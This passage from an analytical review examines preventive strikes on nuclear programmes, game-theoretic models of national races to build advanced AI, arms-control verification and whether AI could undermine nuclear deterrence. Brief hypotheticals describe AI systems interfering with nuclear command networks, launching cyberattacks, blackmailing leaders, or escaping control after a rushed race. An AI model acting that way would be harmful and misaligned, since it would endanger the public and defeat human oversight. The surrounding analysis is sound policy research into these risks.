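Rivals attacked when they could reach the crucial plants and expected to survive the response, and held back when an attack meant war with a great power. This record fits Powell's condition, which compares the expected shift in power with the losses from war, better than it fits the size of the shift alone. The Soviet bomb probably brought the largest shift of all, but the United States did not attack to prevent it. Attacks on a state's nuclear plants almost disappeared once it had a working bomb. The Soviet Union considered striking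 China's plants in 1969 but did not, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 but missed.

The record also supports the models' prediction that a patient rival may wait too long. American intelligence expected both the Soviet and the Chinese test later than they came, although in 2003 it overestimated Iraq's progress towards a weapon. There is less support for the prediction that rivals strike at the last moment. Israel struck reactors in Iraq and Syria years before either country could have had a bomb, perhaps because a reactor is easiest to destroy before it starts. For a rival in that position, the deadline is the last date on which an attack would still work, which can be long before the weapon is ready.

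The models' weakest assumptions are about how much a state expects to lose if its rival gets nuclear weapons, and what happens after an attack. Two American administrations disagreed about the expected loss in the case of China, as did two allies in the case of Syria. Powell's model assumes that war settles the matter, but Iraq restarted its program in secret after it was attacked, and the states that attacked Iran did so again within a year.

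There are only five cases here, and three have the same attacker. A list of programmes also understates how well the threat of attack works, because a government that gave up the idea of a bomb for fear of attack may have left no programme to study. Some of the evidence for motives comes from memoirs and speeches in which leaders defend what they did, and much of the evidence on Iran is still secret.

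Making material for a bomb has also required large installations that take years to build and that satellites can often see. Even so, the United States misjudged when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb and what material China would use in its own, and inspectors cannot find a plant that Iran itself declared. If a technology needed no such installations, a rival would know less about it and have fewer targets to attack.

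## Arms races when each side is unsure how far the other has got

A government that cannot find or destroy its rival's programme can start its own. Either side may then turn out to hold the technology, and neither can be sure which is ahead. War is still a danger, and a side that fears losing the race may also release the technology before it can control it, causing a disaster that could harm both sides.

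### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and releases its AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the release has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

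Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. Each already has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety would not improve that chance enough to be worth it.

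If each team knows only its own capability, its best level of safety is half that capability. A capable team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. If both capabilities are public, the team behind gives up all safety in the hope of overtaking. The leader can then stay ahead only if its level of safety is no greater than its lead.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both are public |
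|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 60% | 40% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Disclosure makes the close race far more dangerous and the uneven one safer. In this example it raises the average risk, but with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5 it cuts that risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues found that total ignorance is always safest, but that public knowledge can be better or worse than private knowledge.

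A capable team also has a selfish reason to prefer secrecy. In the first example, a team with a capability of 1.8 can expect a payoff of 0.81 if both teams keep their capabilities secret, but only 0.65 if both disclose them, because it would then have to cut safety whenever its rival turned out to be close behind.

### How much a small lead matters

In that model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states choose their safety as before, but a state whose score is ahead by *L* wins with probability

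1/(1 + exp(−*mL*)).

The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is random, and as *m* grows, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

The next table applies this formula to the two pairs above, with *e* = 1 and both capabilities public.

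| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a score 0.2 ahead | Risk of disaster, capabilities 1.8 and 1.6 | Risk of disaster, capabilities 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 4% | 8% |
| 5 | 73% | 58% | 42% |
| 20 | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 80% | 40% |

When luck matters a lot, cutting safety barely raises a state's chance of winning, so both states are careful. As decisiveness rises, each has to respond to small cuts by the other. For two equally capable states, the best level of safety is 2/(*me*), capped at 1. Below that cap, doubling the decisiveness halves their safety.

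Emery-Xu and colleagues then compared three information settings. In the *unknown* setting, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the *private* setting, each knows only its own, and in the *public* setting, both know both. The unknown setting is always at least as safe as the private one, but it is unrealistic because states usually have some idea of what they can do.

Whether the public setting is safer than the private one depends on decisiveness, *m*. In a simulation with *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, private knowledge was more dangerous when *m* was below about 6, and public knowledge was more dangerous above that. Public knowledge does harm mainly by setting off close races, which ease quickly when small leads stop mattering. Under private knowledge, much of the danger comes from weak states that cut safety because they expect to be behind, and these states have less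 reason to change their behaviour as decisiveness falls.

The harm from disclosure does not keep growing as races become more decisive. If luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, using the same figures, give a risk of 49.5% with or without disclosure. The case for secrecy in this example therefore depends on the race being fairly decisive but still leaving some room for luck.

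Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens if the loser's safety matters, perhaps because both states run dangerous tests. Each state then invests less in safety, since the other gets part of the benefit. Safety also falls if one state cares less about a disaster, because its more careful opponent has to take less care to keep up.

### What the historical races show

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate how information affects arms races. Sputnik publicly revealed a small Soviet lead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. They use Khrushchev's missile bluff to show that secrecy can also drive a race by making a state think it is behind. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. Most other states openly accept that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch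 up.

These cases show when states raced, but they provide little evidence about whether racing made a disaster more likely. The American missile build-up, for instance, is evidence that spending rose, but not that safety fell. South Africa is also a poor test, because the superpowers that opposed its programme already had nuclear weapons and had no need to race.

The first atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and about how long it would take to build. American spending rose steeply, and physicists kept their results secret instead of publishing them.

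The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. Fear of a German bomb helps explain the hurry, but not all of it, because the project continued to take unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

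### Would a worse disaster slow the race?

The models so far set the value of a disaster at zero, which is also the lowest value a rival's victory can have. In three later models, a disaster can be much worse than losing, and their results differ on whether this restrains the racers.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses steady or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

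Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of

*G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

before subtracting *c*. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, which makes *G* equal to 2. The table gives the payoff to one country.

| This country's choice | The other country's choice | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Steady | 7 | 5 |
| Steady | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
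| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

If *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 5, although each would have had 6 if neither had accelerated. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. It arises whenever *G* is greater than *c*.

If *c* is 3, a country prefers steady development as long as the other country chooses it too. This is a *coordination game*, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. A country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above *G*/*c*, which is two-thirds here. If *c* were 20, a 10% chance would be enough. Restraint requires less trust when the potential disaster is worse, but it always requires some. In the model, the full loss *c* applies as soon as either country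 accelerates, so the other can then join in without adding to the danger.

Abraham and colleagues also studied countries that invest in AI round after round until AGI arrives. Suppose *c* is 1, and before AGI arrives, steady development earns a country 0.5 more per round than accelerating alone. If each country commits to one strategy, restraint is an equilibrium only when the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one in three. Threats to retaliate can make restraint easier to sustain, but only if each country can detect the other's acceleration. The model assumes that both countries know all the payoffs and probabilities, so it leaves out the private information that makes detection difficult.

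A much bleaker conclusion comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Here the race is already under way, and each player must decide when to release AGI. Release costs *I*, succeeds with probability *π* and brings the winner a prize *V*. If it fails, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes the whole prize, releasing first is worth

*πV* − *I* − (1 − *π*)*D*,

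and coming second is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected cost of disaster is the same in both, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player releases once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

With *I* = 10, *π* = 0.5 and *D* = 100, players release AGI when the prize is above 20. A player counting only its own expected losses would need a prize of at least 120 to make release worthwhile. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*, because players in it release AGI even though they expect to lose. If *D* rises to 1,000, the region extends from 20 to 1,020.

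The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of disaster. If a player waits and there is only a 90% chance that the rival releases AGI instead, the prize needed to justify release rises from 20 to 30 with *D* = 100, and to 120 with *D* = 1,000. The size of the disaster therefore matters whenever waiting might prevent it. Tan's argument is strongest in the last stage of a race, when each side is nearly certain that the other is about to act.

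Overconfidence worsens the problem by making players release for smaller prizes. When *D* is 100, a player that thinks its own release would be safe with probability 0.5, but its rival's with probability only 0.45, will release for a prize of 10 instead of 20. A worse potential disaster gives such a player more reason to hurry. Tan concludes that a limited AI accident might speed up the race instead of stopping it.

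Tan expects monitoring to help while each player can see that the other is far from ready. Near the finish, it could set off a sprint, as public knowledge does in the close races described above. Tan therefore proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In the example with *D* = 100, the loser would have to receive about 45% of the prize for the players to wait as long as is best for them jointly. But a winner with overwhelming power could refuse to share, the same commitment problem that weakens other promises of restraint.

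### A pause out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a more hopeful result. In their model, each state chooses to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses can still win, without that risk. Pausing can therefore reduce the danger even while the other side races, whereas in the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Tan it cannot.

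The result depends on *C*, the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and the race is as decisive as one with *m* = 10 in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

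Halving decisiveness lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Lower decisiveness means that luck plays a larger part in which state wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula can't represent that uncertainty because one of the two states always wins.

A known gap in capability creates another problem. If one state is ahead by 0.2 in the more decisive race, the leader pauses while the laggard races when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader expects to win safely, but the laggard thinks it can win only by cutting corners.

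Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause easier to sustain, but they did not include it in their model. A simple extension supports this. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.2, but each thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. The state that is behind then doesn't know that it needs to gamble, so a mutual pause is stable once *C* exceeds about 0.7, compared with 3.6 when both know their positions.

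In that example, as in the unknown setting, states know neither their own position nor their rival's. A government that knows its own programme is weak may still guess that it is behind and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results therefore give no general reason to think that secrecy would help a pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are signs of growing concern, but they are weaker evidence that a government would give up a lead, since signing a declaration or founding an institute requires little sacrifice.

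### Which results hold up

In all five models, narrowing the gap between the payoffs of winning and losing reduces the pressure to race. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues narrow it by lowering enmity, and the other three papers do so by giving the loser more of the benefits. This is the most dependable result because it holds across models that otherwise differ widely. In the models that include decisiveness, increasing it raises the risk almost as consistently, although the risk can fall slightly when decisiveness is at its highest.

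Disclosing progress calms an arms race if it reveals that one side is clearly ahead, but intensifies the race if it reveals that the two are close. Its average effect therefore depends on how often races are close and how much a small lead matters. A government deciding whether to disclose its progress would need to know both.

The models differ on whether a worse disaster gives a side more reason to hold back, because they use different assumptions about what restraint achieves. It does if holding back makes the disaster less likely, but the severity makes no difference if the rival will cause the same disaster anyway.

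Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when *μ* is 1, but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% when *μ* is 4. The risk falls in the second case because, with more teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak one that has cut corners.

All five models also leave out preventive war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress makes miscalculation more likely, and that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed leads developers to neglect safety and security. Both could be right, since openness might reduce the risk of war through misjudgement but raise the risk of an accident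 in a close race.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to build superintelligence would endanger the state that races. They start from two assumptions made by advocates of an American race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive.

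If superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces, that power would have reason to attack a rival's project to build it before the project was finished. The leader could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. Rivals who did not understand the stakes would contradict the assumption that states are well informed. Katzke and Futerman think rivals would probably know about the project because it would be so large. If rivals thought they could win, the race would be close and the leader might lose. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

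A state that finished first would also have to control a hastily developed system powerful enough to defeat the world's strongest armies. If the state succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think that a victory meant to protect American democracy would probably destroy it.

They conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. This is the coordination game that Abraham and colleagues describe, with expected harm from racing large enough to outweigh the gain from accelerating alone. The argument works against an advocate of racing who accepts all its premises, but a government that expects to keep control of the technology, or doubts that its rival would attack, may expect much less harm and still see a prisoner's dilemma.

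### Limiting a race that neither side can see

Even if two governments prefer restraint, they each need to know whether the other is keeping to it. Coe and Vaynman showed in 2020 that this is a major obstacle to arms control, because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. If no level of monitoring does both, the two sides will arm even though both would prefer a deal.

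Verifying that a country has stopped work on a weapon is harder when the technology is secret. Suppose inspectors need to see a laboratory's computer code to confirm that the work has stopped. If the same code reveals how the country defends its networks, inspection could help the rival attack. Inspection could also reveal exactly how far behind the country is, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this may calm the race or make it worse.

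In their chapter of the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe explain why they expect arms control of AI to be especially hard. The difficulty depends on how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. But AI performs similar tasks in business and in war, and both increasingly depend on it, so inspectors would have to look closely to find a violation and would see many unrelated secrets along the way. Vaynman and Volpe use the term *dead zone* for technologies like this, which are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

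Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They are partly discussing a different agreement from Vaynman and Volpe. Under a ban on one enormous project, inspectors might only need to find the project, while under a limit on military AI they would need to judge what ordinary-looking software is for. But if companies develop superintelligence by gradually improving the systems they already sell, the project will be much harder to separate from civilian work, and Vaynman and Volpe's objection will apply to it as well.

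Vaynman and Volpe propose making AI's military uses easier to recognise, rather than limiting AI itself. The leading states and companies would form a cartel and agree on standards for military systems, such as digital watermarks, distinctive hardware or separate networks. Members would share military AI only with countries that accepted the standards. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if membership gave them access to government contracts and protected markets.

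Weapons have become easier to recognise before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground, where heavy loads were easier to launch. This made the two easy to tell apart, but only as a side effect of military and engineering choices. A watermark on software would exist mainly to reassure others, so a state with something to hide would have strong reason to leave it off.

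Vaynman and Volpe recognise that members would be tempted to cheat. They think the cartel could work only if no member could keep a secret lead for long and such a lead brought only a limited military advantage.

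## Whether advanced AI could give one state a decisive, hidden advantage

Nobody knows how large a military advantage AI could give one state, or how well that state could hide it. If one state could use AI to disarm another and prepare to do so in secret, the most dangerous versions of the earlier models would apply. The models would matter much less if AI gave only a modest military advantage, or if governments could easily see how far their rivals had progressed.

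### How AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent

A nuclear power deters attack through its *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate with the weapons that survive a first strike. An attacker could defeat this capability by destroying the victim's weapons, cutting them off from their commanders, or shooting down those that are launched. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI could help with the first two. Autonomous weapons could hit command posts and nuclear forces very quickly, and AI-based intelligence could make missiles and submarines much easier to find. Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who fear that AI could also make a leak-proof missile defence possible.

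*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how a state might search for mobile missile launchers and submarines. On land, drones could watch launchers continuously while software combined their images with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could warn of passing submarines. Software could then predict where to look next.

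The case for a decisive advantage also depends on the speed of progress. AI systems already do much of the work of building new AI systems, and better ones might improve their successors even faster, a process called an *intelligence explosion*. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

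### Why a disarming strike would still be a gamble

In a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand.

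Suppose the victim has a total of 50 launchers and submarines, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 60% chance of destroying them all. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.98% chance against each. But the outcomes may not be independent. If the attacker relies on a single AI method to find the submarines, the method may work against all of them or none, and the chance of complete success could be close to 99%. The attacker would still be risking its cities on a method it had never used in war.

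Tan gives a formula for how large the prize must be to justify a nuclear first strike:

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*.

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *I* is the cost of the attack, and *D* is the damage if the enemy retaliates. With *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the prize must be worth about 683 to justify the strike if *π* is 0.6, but only about 20 if *π* is 0.99. In Tan's model of the AI race, by contrast, the size of the disaster does not affect the decision, partly because Tan assumes the loser could not strike back against such a dominant winner. Fearon disputes that assumption.

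The victim can also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon points out that if a commander chooses between plans by privately tossing a coin, no AI can predict the choice without seeing the coin. Commanders could choose routes for submarines and launchers in the same way. In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Geist goes further, arguing that combining many sensors' readings into one reliable picture may be beyond any computer. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, writes that Geist thinks targets will keep escaping detection by moving and by exploiting ambiguity and complicated surroundings. Geist also imagines "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that would deceive an enemy's sensors, so AI could help the side that is hiding as well as the side searching for it.

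Geist's argument from the limits of computing is the most ambitious of these, but it has a gap, because a problem that is unsolvable in general can still have good approximate solutions in the cases that matter. An attacker would need only the positions of a few submarines, not a perfect picture of the ocean.

Horowitz has more practical doubts. After locating a launcher, the attacker must still pass its position to a weapon, and the weapon must then reach the launcher. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away after a half-hour missile flight. Underwater drones are small, have little power and communicate poorly. Watching even a few narrow passages would take very many sensors.

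Missile defence has a different problem, because nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory, or keep missile submarines in a lake such as Baikal, where enemy navies could not hunt them. These measures might restore deterrence, but they would also be dangerous, since a government that found a foreign bomb hidden in one of its cities would probably not see it as defensive.

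A cyberattack on nuclear command systems would need the least new hardware, so a state could prepare it quickly and hide it well. But Fearon argues that the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the victim's nuclear weapons before the victim repaired its systems. The victim could also disconnect those systems from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. He offers no defence against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but notes that such an AI would raise more serious concerns than nuclear weapons.

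### Whether the defender would have time

Fearon's reply relies on countermeasures, but a state can counter only what it knows or suspects, so hiding a new weapon delays the response to it. Some countermeasures are slow even when the danger is known. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's Columbia-class missile submarines. The first has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Its designers therefore have to guess what sensors will be able to do decades from now.

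Slow production hampers the attacker too. Fearon observes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until people have built the factories and worked out thousands of details about how the armed forces will use it. A state that wanted to watch every ocean would have to manufacture and place the sensors, and its rival might notice. The defender's decoys, paper codes and unpredictable patrols are cheaper and quicker to put in place. The defender is in most danger from an attack that consists mainly of software or uses sensors and missiles the attacker already has.

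Horowitz's case is weakest if AI speeds up research in general. He deliberately discusses only systems built for particular tasks, not AI that could do almost any intellectual work. His doubts about tracking submarines depend on the limits of batteries, electronics and underwater communication, and he accepts that the danger would grow if these technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. Experts' forecasts have been too cautious before. In a 2017 survey he cites, the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself, but AI systems are already producing new mathematical results.

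Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to conceive of, just as viruses were dangerous before anyone could have imagined them. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it is an equally fair warning against confidently predicting that superintelligence would bring dominance. Some of the limits Fearon describes would also apply to an AI however intelligent it was, since it still could not see a coin toss in a closed room or rehearse a nuclear war.

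Fearon's argument is strong against the claim that a state could be *confident* of disarming a nuclear power, but it gives much less reason to rule out smaller advantages. He accepts that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan, and that a state able to clear its own networks of intruders while disabling its enemy's networks could gain a great deal, at least for a time. AI could therefore be disruptive in a war over Taiwan without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

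Nuclear weapons would still limit what the winner of such a war could demand. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side may win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion.

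### What a rival can see

A state that did gain an advantage from AI might be able to hide it. In her chapter of the collection, Kreps points out that progress in AI lies in data, code and private computing clusters, which outsiders find hard to assess. Brundage, in his chapter, is more hopeful that outsiders can assess the clusters. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres require construction and electricity that outsiders can observe. Governments can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have.

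A state's AI capability depends only partly on its computing power, which is itself hard to assess. A country may operate a data centre on another's territory, and the building's exterior doesn't show whether the work inside is civilian or military. Better algorithms can also get more from the same chips. Suppose a rival estimates that the holder has a million chips and is wrong by at most 10%, but the holder's algorithms may be anywhere from equally efficient to four times as efficient as the rival's. The holder's chips could then be worth anywhere from 0.9 million to 4.4 million of the rival's own. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the algorithms, which satellites can't observe.

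A rival can test published models, which gives it a minimum estimate of the other side's capability. But the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The gap between released and unreleased models depends partly on commercial pressure. Brundage reported in 2025 that outside testers had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Faster releases keep the public evidence more current, but the rival learns nothing from them about a model that a company uses only for its own research.

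Even from accurate test scores, the rival could infer little about how a war would go. Horowitz argues that leadership in a technology is less than half of what turns it into military power, and that the rest is strategy, training and organisation. In the American Civil War, reliable breech-loading and repeating rifles were available from the start, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew.

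Horowitz thinks that armed forces tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about as much as it deserves. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deaths by friendly fire. This seriously complicates the signalling models, which assume that the holder knows its own type. A holder that overrates its AI may act with complete conviction, and a rival that correctly reads that confidence will then overrate the AI too.

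Spies may reduce the secrecy. Brundage cites RAND Corporation research that found leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. He concludes that other countries will not be far behind the United States and that their main constraint will be computing power. Unlike ordinary intelligence, a stolen model gives the rival the capability as well as knowledge of it. If the theft itself stays secret, the holder will overestimate its lead. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues warn that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems.

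Proving a capability can be as difficult as hiding one. A state can easily show that its AI is good at mathematics or programming, but if it shows that it can track a rival's submarines, the rival will change how it operates them. Proving the absence of a capability is harder, because the state would have to account for all its computing power. Brundage calls the unaccounted-for part "dark compute" and thinks that a combination of hardware and software checks could reduce it to an acceptable level. Those checks do not yet exist in a form that governments could rely on.

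### When companies hold the capability

The models represent the holder as a single player, but private companies develop most of the leading AI systems, so the holder's private information is divided. A company knows what its best system can do, while the armed forces know which military problems they would need it to solve. Neither may be able to judge the resulting advantage without the other.

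Companies' commercial motives make the holder's signals harder to interpret. Companies usually release powerful models to win customers. A release is good evidence of capability because anyone can test the product, but it is poor evidence of the government's intentions. Boasts about unreleased models are weaker evidence of capability, since a company that wants to impress investors has a reason to exaggerate. Kreps warns that companies follow timetables and incentives that can differ from their government's, so a rival may respond to a commercial decision as if it were official policy. A company could also undo its government's attempt to signal restraint by launching a new product.

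A company can also pass its capability to the rival by selling it. Researchers in China have reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, to train AI for defence (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Those researchers would learn something about American capability from using the models, even if the US government never meant to reveal it.

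Under a voluntary framework introduced in 2026, the US government can get access to leading American models before their release. This may help it understand what the companies have, but it could also make China more suspicious, because the US government may learn of a new capability before China does. China now has more reason to see an unreleased model as a state secret rather than a company's.

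### What Chinese military researchers fear

Beliefs about AI can affect a crisis even if they are wrong. Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do. Chris Buckley of the New York Times found some evidence of Chinese thinking in a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The newspaper published his findings on 23 November, and *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises them.

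The researchers fear that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, leaving too few to retaliate. Two of them, from the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that the United States could come to make nuclear decisions in 90 seconds or less, down from 15 to 30 minutes. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing expects AI to make its missiles much harder to protect. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

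China has fewer nuclear weapons to lose than the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) puts its stockpile at about 620 warheads, whereas the United States has around 1,800 deployed and more in storage. But China is already taking the kind of countermeasures Fearon expects. Stanciuc reports that it has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July, and is testing AI that could help its missiles evade defences. Forecasters widely expect it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. China may have other reasons for this build-up, so it does not prove that fear of AI is driving policy.

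The studies are better evidence of what worries Chinese specialists than of what American AI can do. Military researchers everywhere have some reason to stress foreign threats, and China's leaders may not share their views. The 90-second figure concerns how fast the United States could decide, not whether it could find the missiles. Horowitz adds that armed forces have strong reasons to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, and that the United States has promised to do so.

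Even so, the fear could be dangerous. Horowitz expects states to take greater risks with AI when they are less confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. A nervous government might rely more on computers to detect an attack, or plan to launch its missiles on warning of one. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that in a crisis, even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire.

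AI could also cause the incident that starts a crisis. American and Chinese security experts are urging their governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyberattack. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the action.

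### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

Kreps supports her case for a faster and more open race by comparing the years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI could eventually help by simulating how a rival would interpret a threat or a blockade. Until then, she wants governments to track one another's progress through published tests and visible computing power.

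Brundage thinks AI would advance too quickly for governments to adapt. The superpowers took many years to develop the diplomacy and military contacts that made the Cold War more stable, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. His evidence of haste is that companies have released products with faults they could have found earlier. This shows that competition can weaken caution, but it is only indirect evidence of how governments would behave in a nuclear crisis.

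A simple calculation illustrates their disagreement. If the uncertain period lasts 20 years and carries a 2% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 33%. If a faster race shortens the period to three years but raises the yearly risk to 10%, the total falls to about 27%. With a yearly risk of 15%, it rises to about 39%. A faster race is safer only if the shorter period outweighs the higher yearly risk, and nobody has reliable figures for the yearly risk in either case.

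Kreps's conclusion also depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can track each other's progress. If they can't, a faster race would give them less time to correct their mistakes. A fast race could also leave one state well ahead, replacing uncertainty with the kind of sudden power shift that makes attack tempting. Her case for openness is therefore stronger than her case for haste, although openness could intensify a close race.

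They also expected different timetables. In 2025 Kreps put AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's expectation, though his deadline is still a year off. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues note that many experts now expect AGI within a decade. These forecasts don't cover when AI could find a submarine or when a navy would trust it to do so.

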